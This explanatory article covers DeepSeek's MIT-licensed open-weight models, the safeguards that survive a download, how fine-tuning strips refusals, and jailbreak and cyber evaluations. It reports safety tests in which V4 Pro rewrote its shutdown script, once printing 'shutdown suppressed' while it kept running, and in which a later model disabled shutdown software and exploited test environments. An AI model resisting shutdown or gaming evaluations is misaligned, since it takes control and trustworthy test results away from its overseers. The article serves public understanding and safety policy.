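# DeepSeek's MIT-licensed open-weight models and the debate over AI proliferation

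## What DeepSeek released and what the MIT License allows

DeepSeek is a Chinese company, founded in 2023, that develops large language models, AI systems that answer questions, write software and do other tasks by producing text. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it offers its models through a website, an app and a paid programming interface. It also publishes the models themselves as files that anyone can download and keep. Since January 2025 it has released them under the MIT License, a short, permissive licence from ordinary software that lets people use, change and resell whatever it covers. The releases put DeepSeek at the centre of an argument over AI proliferation, the spread of AI capabilities to people whom the developer can't select or monitor.

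### Weights, and what a download adds

The files contain weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model outputs. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them to numbers, and combines those numbers with its weights through many multiplications and additions to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. During training, the developer adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens until the predictions are good, then trains the model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse some requests. The same weights store the results of both stages, so anyone who has them and a program to do the arithmetic has the whole model.

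A customer of a hosted service sends text to the company's servers and receives text back. The company can filter either one, keep logs, close the account or replace the model. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) retired V4 Flash, a model it had released in April, and announced that all requests for the larger V4 Pro would soon go to a newer model, V4.1 Flash. Customers of the service had to switch models, but people who had downloaded the weights did not. One outside host, Doubleword, in *DeepSeek V4-Flash*, gives 30 October as the day it stopped serving the April model, about seven weeks after DeepSeek did.

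Someone with a copy of the model can run it without sending prompts to DeepSeek, inspect the numbers inside it as it works, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. They can also rent it out. DeepSeek put a new V4 Pro online on 13 August 2026. By 24 August the chipmaker NVIDIA, for example, was hosting it on its own trial service, under its own terms, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026). On 27 August NVIDIA published a compressed version, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026).

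A model that outsiders can download in this way is an open-weight model, and one that they can reach only through a service is a closed model. The strongest open-weight models can still be too large for a personal computer. R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, takes up more than 650 GB. In *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explained that his laptop, with 64 GB of memory, could run models of up to about 50 GB, so he used a much smaller relative of R1, an 8.5 GB download. DeepSeek's large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token (37 billion of R1's 671 billion), so they need little computation for their size, but the machine still needs access to all the weights. In practice, the full models run on servers, which users must buy, rent or reach through a host.

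### The releases

| Model | Date | Weights | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 671 billion | DeepSeek's own |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion (over 650 GB) | MIT |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | listed as 685 billion | MIT |
| V4 Pro, preview | 24 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (865 GB) | MIT |
| V4 Flash, preview | 24 April 2026 | 284 billion (160 GB) | MIT |
| V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August 2026 | listed as 1.7 trillion (893 GB) | MIT |
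| V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026 | 552 billion | MIT |
| V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October 2026 | 552 billion | MIT |

DeepSeek released the code for V2 and the first V3 under the MIT License but put the weights under a licence of its own, as a contributor pointed out in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum. With R1, it put the weights under MIT and rewrote the user agreement for its online service to let customers use the service's outputs for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) told users to "distill & commercialize freely". Many people would have had no use for 650 GB of weights but could easily buy a few million tokens of R1's reasoning and train a small model on them.

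Two months later DeepSeek updated V3 and moved it to MIT as well, ["just like DeepSeek-R1"](#) in the company's words.

That notice, from DeepSeek (2025), did not mention a change in size, though TechNode, in *DeepSeek upgrades V3 model with more parameters, open source shift* (2025), reported growth from 671 to 685 billion weights. The difference probably comes from how the weights were counted, since R1's page gives both figures. The models did grow with V4. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought V4 Pro was the largest open-weight model yet, at more than twice the size of its predecessor, V3.2, from December 2025. For the August version, Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, at first found only a hosted model, then noted the release of the weights in an update.

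DeepSeek's documentation lists its releases up to 13 November 2026. The newest model on the list is V4.1 Flash 1017, and the V4.1 Pro that the company promised in September is not there. On 2 December DeepSeek published inference code (the software that runs a model) adapted to Huawei's Ascend chips. 崔 (2026) explained in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* that weights carry the ability a model gained in training, while inference code affects how fast and how cheaply hardware can turn that ability into a service.

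The licensing of the six small models released with R1 is more complicated. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning other companies' open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series and two from Meta's Llama 3 series, on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. R1's model page notes that the Qwen models came under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, and the Llama models under Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 licences. Willison noticed an MIT label on the two Llama-based models and doubted that it was compatible with Meta's terms. That doubt seems right, because DeepSeek can give away its own contribution but cannot waive Meta's conditions, which include an acceptable use policy. A careful company would treat Meta's terms as still binding on the 8-billion and 70-billion Llama versions, and keep the Apache notices on the other four. R1 itself avoids this problem because DeepSeek built it on its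 own V3.

### Why "open source" is disputed

DeepSeek described R1 as "fully open-source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, asks for more than weights. Its AI definition, published in October 2024, requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), developers must also provide the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

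*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to release all their training data. The Open Source Initiative argued there that requiring this would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems that can be trained on open data alone. Critics reply that nobody can fully reproduce or check a system without its training data.

R1 does not meet even the compromise. The European Open Source AI Index, in *DeepSeek R1*, found no training code in the model's repository. The only information it found about the data for the underlying V3 model was a claim that they total 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English, and it found little about the later training beyond a figure of 1.5 million examples. A good description of the data, together with the training code, could have been enough, even without the data itself. V4's technical paper still gives token counts without naming any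 datasets, The Decoder reported in *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

Contributors from the European index, writing on the *DeepSeek-R1* thread, called the models "at best 'open weights'" and too closed for serious auditing. This is a fair criticism of the training data, since an outsider cannot establish what R1 was trained on. But it is too harsh about behaviour, which anyone with the weights can test at length. The missing data also hardly matter for misuse, because anyone who wants to misuse R1 needs the weights and already has them. "Open-weight" is the more exact term for everything DeepSeek has released.

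### The old licence and the MIT License

DeepSeek wrote its own licence in October 2023, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces as *DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0*. It already let users copy, modify, host and sell the model without paying, but it prohibited eleven kinds of use. These include military use "in any way", harm to minors, harassment, discrimination, and "fully automated decision making that adversely impacts an individual's legal rights". The list has no separate entry for biological weapons or breaking into computers, so a general ban on unlawful use has to cover both.

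Anyone who passed the model on or offered it as a hosted service had to include the same restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the next user. DeepSeek also counted any model trained on its model's outputs as a derivative, so the restrictions applied to distilled models too.

The MIT License has no such restrictions. It lets anyone with a copy "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense" and sell it, according to *Broad Permission Grant* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The one condition is that copies keep the copyright and permission notices, and the developer accepts no liability for damage, as ConductAtlas notes in *DeepSeek Model License*. DeepSeek explained the switch in a press release, translated by Geopolitechs in *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, saying that non-standard licences "may increase the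 cognitive burden on developers". The company did not say whether the old restrictions had worked.

In adopting the MIT License, DeepSeek gave up a list of use restrictions that would have been hard to enforce against many users. It would have had to learn of a violation, identify the violator and bring a case under Chinese law in the courts of Hangzhou, its home city. That was a credible threat to an identifiable firm with assets and business in China, a weaker one to a foreign firm, and none to an anonymous user. DeepSeek had also reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it could not remotely disable a copy on a disconnected machine. Under the MIT License, it can object only to people who redistribute the model without the required notices. Someone who runs R1 privately cannot breach the MIT License, but criminal law still applies to them, as it did under the old licence.

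### Publishing weights, and publishing them under MIT

DeepSeek's MIT release involved two decisions that the debate often treats as one: whether to publish the weights, and on what terms. Other developers make these decisions differently. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) found DeepSeek's continued use of the MIT License notable at a time when other licences were becoming "more bespoke and exclusionary". Comparing how the possible outcomes affect a law-abiding company, a researcher and a criminal makes the effect of each decision clearer.

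If DeepSeek offered only its service, the company using it would have to send its customers' data to DeepSeek and accept whatever model DeepSeek chose to run. The researcher could ask the model questions but could not look inside it, and DeepSeek might withdraw it before anyone could repeat the experiment. The criminal would need an account, and every request would pass through DeepSeek's systems. False names and careful wording would get some requests through, but DeepSeek could still notice the misuse and cut the user off.

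If DeepSeek published the weights under the 2023 licence, the company could run the model on its own servers, but its lawyers would have to copy the restrictions into every customer contract, and it would need a different model if it supplied an army. The researcher would gain almost everything that a download offers, though the licence's ban on "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements" is vague enough to worry a team that provokes a model into bad answers in order to study them. The criminal's position would change greatly, because he would no longer need an account or face DeepSeek's logs and filters, and would be bound only by a promise not to break the law.

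If the MIT License replaces that licence, the company's lawyers have less to worry about, the army's supplier can use the model, and the researcher can publish a distilled model on any terms. The criminal gains nothing directly, because he was already ignoring the old terms. Publishing the model affects all of them, but the choice of licence matters mainly to those who obey it.

The change of licence still has some effect on misuse, because few people can run 865 GB of weights themselves, so a criminal may well use a copy on somebody else's servers. The 2023 licence required hosts to hold their users to its list of restrictions. Under MIT, hosts may set rules, as NVIDIA does, but don't have to. A simpler licence also attracts more hosts and more altered versions, so there are more places to find a copy. These effects are real but secondary, since a duty to enforce restrictions limits misuse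 only as far as hosts are willing to monitor their customers. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that, under a policy DeepSeek published in December 2026, a model cleared for its hosted service needs a further approval before its weights are released.

The debate over these releases centers on three claims. Critics say open weights spread dangerous capability, which is true only if the models can help with serious harm and the people who download them could not have got similar help elsewhere. Critics also say safeguards can be removed, because a provider's filters stay on its servers and outsiders with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. Supporters say research and public scrutiny benefit, because outsiders can examine, repeat and build on work they would otherwise have to take on trust. All three claims could be true, in which case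 the dispute is about how large the risks are relative to the benefits.

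## Which safeguards survive a download

Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for help with something dangerous. Its effects are in the weights, so they arrive with the download. A provider may also filter requests and answers, monitor use and ban accounts, but these service safeguards stay on its servers.

DeepSeek's R1 had both kinds of protection. Late in its training, a second model scored R1's responses for safety, and DeepSeek adjusted R1's weights to favour responses that scored well. DeepSeek had trained this scorer on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used such scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer risked teaching R1 to exploit flaws in the scorer.

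DeepSeek's own service added a further check. Software compared each question with a list of keywords. If something matched, it sent the question and R1's answer to V3, along with eleven safety standards, and the service could withdraw the exchange if V3 found a violation. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the results of the 400 steps but not this check. A company could build its own, as DeepSeek recommended, using the instructions to V3 printed in full in the R1 paper, but someone looking for dangerous answers has no reason to do so.

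### Why refusals can be trained away

A model's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in the same weights as its knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can train them further. Safety training makes refusal the most likely response to those requests, but it tends to leave intact what the model learned earlier about subjects such as chemistry. More training can make refusal unlikely again, at a tiny fraction of the cost of teaching the model chemistry. A customer of a hosted service, by contrast, can only look for a wording that gets past the refusal.

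Fine-tuning can also change more about a model than the person doing it intends. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), an update to a scientific review for which some 30 countries provide advisers, describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after outsiders fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

DeepSeek acknowledged in the R1 paper's ethics statement that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections". It also said that R1's stronger reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable.

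### DeepSeek's own tests of R1

A revised version of the R1 paper, which draws on benchmark results from April 2025, has a safety appendix that compares the model with and without the service's check. DeepSeek has since replaced R1 several times, so the figures are out of date, but they distinguish unusually clearly between the model's own safeguards and the one added by the service.

DeepSeek wrote 20 questions on each of 28 topics, from discrimination to drug-making, in both Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and refused. DeepSeek then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and ran the test again.

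| Set-up | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, plain questions | Refused, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with the service's check | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with the service's check | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

R1 by itself refused almost no jailbreak requests, and nearly all the refusals came from safeguards that DeepSeek kept on its servers. V3 refused far more without those safeguards, though DeepSeek built both models on the same base. R1's weakness therefore had more to do with how DeepSeek trained it than with its weights being open.

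In the appendix, DeepSeek credits R1 with handling questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptionally well. That is fair when the service's check is included, as 6.6% of those answers were unsafe, the lowest rate of the four categories. Without the check, the rate was 28.9%, the second highest. DeepSeek also rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two were close on plain questions, where GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 22.0%, but with jailbreaks GPT-4o's rate rose only to 30.4%. GPT-4o was tested with whatever filters OpenAI ran around it, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models themselves, but it does reflect the choice open to somebody who wants a dangerous answer.

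Many responses counted as "unsafe" have nothing to do with weapons. On HarmBench, a public test, R1's safety score was 89.3 with the check and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek attributed R1's poor result partly to requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which R1 provided.

### Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test V4 Pro 0813, the August version. Concordia published its findings in late November. According to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia designed the tests and ran them through a programming interface (API), sending prompts and reading replies without looking inside the model.

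The report runs to 84 pages and 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measure what the model can do, thirteen how it tends to behave and seven how well it withstands attack. The evaluations cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the results with those of the April version of V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3.

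The new V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. The main worries were cyberattacks and biology. The model can help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored above human baselines on selected biology benchmarks and may help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. It had extensive chemistry knowledge but did not match the strongest models.

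Safety had improved substantially since April. V4 Pro had become much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, although it still did clearly worse at this than the other models, and its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot. Its safety depended heavily on guardrails, the protective layers that Concordia switched on for some tests and off for others. V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models when the guardrails were on, but it broke safety rules much more often when they were off. The tests without guardrails come closest to a fresh download, which has its safety training intact but no protective layers around it.

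Concordia also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach after each refusal. These lowered V4 Pro's score on a 100-point safety scale by about 40 to 65 points, depending on the area. Guardrails improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. One range can't be subtracted from the other, because the largest loss and the largest gain may be in different areas. But the guardrails seem to have helped less here than in DeepSeek's test of R1, where they cut unsafe answers under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%. One likely reason is that DeepSeek used ready-made jailbreaks, which a filter can catch more easily than adaptive attacks. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, notes that FAR.AI, an American research group, had called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in an earlier stress test.

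*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes the result that drew the headlines. V4 Pro worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off once it had finished its task. Without guardrails, it rewrote such scripts in 40% of relevant cases, and in one of these the altered script printed "shutdown suppressed" while the model kept running. With guardrails, it rewrote them in 12% of cases. A company that downloads V4 Pro to run as an agent and adds no protection of its own should expect a rate closer to 40%.

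That number is hard to interpret because V4 Pro often recognised that it was being tested. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of unguarded shutdown runs. Concordia advises caution in reading the shutdown results for the same reason, and also saw some tendency for the model to look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle and tamper with it more freely. The problem isn't limited to DeepSeek. In the international report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

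A separate set of tests had produced a very similar figure a month earlier. Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, ran 34 evaluations on the smaller V4.1 Flash 1017 in October 2026, with no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate dropped to 2%. Fangcun, too, found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Still, two groups got similar results with different DeepSeek models, so the behaviour is less likely to be a quirk of one test. The drop to 2% also suggests that an honest operator can prevent much of this behaviour with a plain instruction.

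Concordia's method has another limit, which matters more for open weights. An API test can show how V4 Pro responds to an attacker's prompts, but not how it would behave after retraining, which people who hold the weights can do. For them, Concordia's scores probably overstate how much protection remains. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 requires tests without service guardrails for any model the company intends to release openly. That condition alone doesn't reproduce what a determined downloader can do, because the model keeps its safety training when the guardrails are off.

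### Attempts to make safeguards stick

Researchers have tried to build protections that survive retraining. One approach, unlearning, aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model or make the model resist harmful changes. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo it. Another approach suppresses a concept such as violence in the model's internal workings, but people who can fine-tune models can often reverse that too. Overall, Bengio and colleagues judged the current protections for open-weight models immature.

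Filtering the pretraining data looks more promising. The developer removes dangerous material before the model learns from it, so an attacker must supply the missing knowledge. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove, and curated training data as the hardest to strip out. It also recommends that developers retrain a model for harm before release to see the worst it could do, which would fill the gap that an API test leaves. The agreement between the Consensus and the international report is weaker evidence than it looks, since Yoshua Bengio and several other writers worked on both.

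Filtering training data seems to work better against complicated harms, such as help with developing a weapon, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. It is also hard to be sure that a filter has found every dangerous passage in trillions of tokens. DeepSeek had a milder version of this problem when it tried to keep test questions out of V3's training data. It searched for matching ten-word sequences and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, but conceded that paraphrases could still get through. Dangerous knowledge is harder to search for because there is no list of exact questions to match.

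A developer may also not want to filter out dangerous knowledge. Repairing software and breaking into it require overlapping skills, so a filter strict enough to keep a model from helping intruders would spoil it for DeepSeek's customers who use it for coding. Filtering therefore suits narrow biological topics better than cyberattacks, which were one of Concordia's two main concerns. A model that never learned a dangerous procedure can also still read one that a user supplies.

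### Is safety training on open weights pointless?

It is largely true that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals, at least with some technical skill. But safety training is pointless for open-weight models only if the people who could remove the refusals are also the people the refusals would have protected against.

Most users of DeepSeek's open-weight models probably don't strip out the safety training, though there seems to be no good count of how many do. Many never hold the weights. Fangcun said that V4.1 Flash 1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, in the week after its release, and processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there. Those customers get whatever safety training the host's copy contains. The default safety training also matters to many companies that run their own copy, because they want a program that writes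 code or answers customers and would be embarrassed by one that explained how to make explosives. Even R1, which did badly, avoided an unsafe answer to about three-quarters of DeepSeek's plain questions with no filter around it.

Few people know how to retrain a model, but this offers less protection than it seems to, because one of them can remove the safeguards and publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. Bengio and colleagues describe numerous open-weight models that people have fine-tuned specifically for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse material of children. Those are different systems from DeepSeek's, but they show that models with their safeguards removed can spread well beyond experts.

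Defenders of open release point out that closed models' safeguards fail too. In the November 2025 update, skilled attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards of major models about half the time, although developers reported a falling success rate. DeepSeek's jailbreaks drew unsafe answers from Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.2% of cases. But a closed model's provider can block a jailbreak for everyone once it notices it and close the attacker's account, and the attacker must get past the safeguards again with the next request. Someone who retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards has to do so only once, and DeepSeek can neither see the result nor recall it.

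Safety training is worth having because it prevents accidents and casual misuse, which account for most incidents, but it only briefly delays a determined attacker. The gravest fears about proliferation concern people who want a weapon or a way into a hospital's computers and will spend weeks trying to get it. When weighing that risk, a developer should assume that refusals trained into published weights offer almost no protection, and judge the release by what the model can do once they are removed.

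## Whether releasing the weights spreads dangerous capability

If refusals cannot stop a determined attacker, the case against releasing a model rests on what the model can do. The argument that open weights spread dangerous capability needs four premises:

1. The model materially helps people do serious harm.
2. Releasing it reaches people who could not otherwise get that help.
3. The developer cannot reverse the release or monitor what people do with their copies.
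4. Defenders do not gain as much from the model, or not soon enough.

The premise that a release cannot be reversed is the easiest to accept, because DeepSeek cannot recall downloaded copies, though companies that host the models can still monitor their own customers. Whether the other premises are true depends on evidence and can vary from one model to the next.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Suppose that 20 criminal groups a year break into hospital networks with existing tools, and that a new model raises that number to 22. Even if all 22 groups use the new model, its marginal risk is the break-ins by two additional groups a year.

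Examining the model alone therefore isn't enough to check the premise about reach. A dangerous answer from V4 Pro adds little if the same person could have got it from a textbook, a jailbroken closed model or another company's open weights. When V4 came out in April 2026, close substitutes existed. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, rated V4 as probably the strongest Chinese model, but only narrowly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.AI's GLM 5.1 did about as well on most public benchmarks. By August, the best open-weight models were ahead of DeepSeek's in every dangerous area that Concordia tested.

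A low price can also make a model riskier. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on long simulated cyberattacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Running the weights on one's own servers will cost a different amount, but a low price still lets people make many attempts they could not have afforded before.

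### How far V4 Pro trails closed models

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. It matters to marginal risk because closed models also help some attackers, and because it is how long defenders have before a new ability is available to everyone. Estimates for the April version of V4 Pro range from two months to more than seven.

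| Tests | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| CAISI's suite | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to these benchmarks in advance, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, slightly above Opus 4.6. But it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs from one language to another, and 46% to Opus's 63% on a largely private set of abstract puzzles.

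One likely reason is that developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or because the questions turn up in their data, but not towards questions they have never seen. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did worse than Opus on hacking challenges that CAISI took from an existing training platform. The model may be weaker at long tasks that require using tools. A faulty set-up is unlikely to be the cause, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test.

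CAISI used a method from educational testing to combine the results. The method gives each model one ability score, θ, and each task one difficulty score, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so its odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) are e^(θ−δ). CAISI then rescaled the ability scores so that each additional 200 points triples the odds.

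OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5 has roughly 12 times V4 Pro's odds. GPT-5.5 should solve a task 58% of the time if V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, and 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the ratio between about 10 and 16 if the errors are independent. Opus 4.6, which looked equal to V4 Pro on DeepSeek's benchmarks, scored 999, giving it about three times V4 Pro's odds.

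These figures measure general ability, and cyber tasks make up only a fifth of the weight. On the hacking challenges alone, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about five times V4 Pro's. This is consistent with the larger ratio the method gives for a single task, because totals that mix easy and hard tasks tend to show a smaller ratio.

AISI tested only cyber skills. Each of its 70 tasks tests a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a compiled program does. The tasks range in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert level. With five attempts at each task, V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5. It occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request was enough to get it to comply.

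The simulated attack requires a model to combine such skills over 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, V4 Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest cyber model even when it was new. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders, so a model that got through one might still fail against a well-run company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

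AISI's figures are more useful for the proliferation argument than the overall scores because they measure a dangerous skill directly. They suggest that V4 Pro could give a moderately skilled attacker real help with parts of an attack but was much less able to carry out a whole attack for someone unskilled. Concordia reached a similar conclusion about the August version.

### Whether dangerous knowledge leads to harm

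In February 2025, soon after R1 came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the podcast ChinaTalk that the model had produced rare information about bioweapons in Anthropic's tests and had done worse on them than any other model the company had tested. He said he did not think DeepSeek's models were literally dangerous yet, but that they might soon be.

Anthropic's test showed that R1 would answer questions about making a weapon, which is a failure of its safety training, but it did not show that someone with those answers could make one. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, which is a reason to want the test published but not to dismiss it.

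In a randomised trial, Hong and colleagues studied 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is some evidence against assuming that a model with high benchmark scores can make an amateur capable in the laboratory, and a reason for caution about Concordia's finding that V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biology tests.

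The trial doesn't settle the question for V4, because it used models from mid-2025 and V4 came out in April 2026. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't rule out a modest benefit. And a trial of novices provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training and get stuck on one difficult step.

Actual cases of misuse would be better evidence than any test, but there seems to be no well-documented public case of someone causing serious harm with a downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model. A report that criminals had "used DeepSeek" would support the argument against releasing the weights only if they had run their own copy or used another host that allowed what DeepSeek would have blocked. If they had used DeepSeek's own website or paid API, the case would count against its hosted service instead.

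The lack of known cases of harm is weak evidence that the models are safe. DeepSeek cannot see how people use the models privately, and investigators who find malicious code often can't tell which model wrote it. Still, the claim that these releases have caused serious harm currently lacks good support.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Tom Uren, who writes about cybersecurity policy, argues that progress in open-weight models defeats limits on access to closed ones. A company may let only trusted customers use a model with strong hacking capabilities, but if an open-weight model matches it within months, everyone else gets the same capabilities without the restrictions.

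The lag estimates support the first half of that argument. AISI found that the leading open-weight models of 2026 were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. If the recent lag held, open-weight models would match them between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, because its results did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat those jumps.

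Limits on closed models can still help even if they last only months, provided defenders use the time. AISI treats the lag as a period of preparation, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. This helps some defenders a great deal and others hardly at all, because a cloud provider can fix its own servers within days, while a hospital may run equipment that nobody has updated for years. The benefit also decreases as the lag shrinks.

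Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote a survey of open models, argues against alarm over open weights. The best evidence for his position is that V4 Pro, when released, was behind closed models in capability and close to other open ones, so stopping that one release would have kept little from attackers. Defenders also benefit from the weights. A bank can use a local copy of V4 Pro to search its code for flaws without showing the code to another company. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek gives this kind of local defence as a reason for keeping its models open.

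The reply to Lambert is that attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from the same tool. A defender has to patch every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. The difference could be larger in biology, because a new vaccine or treatment takes far longer to distribute than a software update. Cyber lag estimates therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about biology, and AISI itself says its results don't support inferences about other capabilities.

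### DeepSeek's rule for withholding weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will manage what it calls systemic risk. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but, for the first time, said when it would not release them. The next day the document was gone from DeepSeek's website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (Guancha, 2026). Guancha worked from copies other people had saved and gave no reason for the removal, so it is uncertain whether DeepSeek still stands by the exact wording.

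The rule covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models, then assigns it to a tier. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, notes that the tiers don't depend on overall rankings, so a generally mediocre model can still be placed in the top tier for one risk.

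| Tier | Position in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigation and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | As for L2, plus a documented safety margin below the red line |

This rule is largely based on marginal risk. DeepSeek requires the least of a model that adds nothing to what people can already download, and the most of one that would make the abilities of the best closed models available to everyone. The tests without service safeguards apply to open-weight candidates in every tier.

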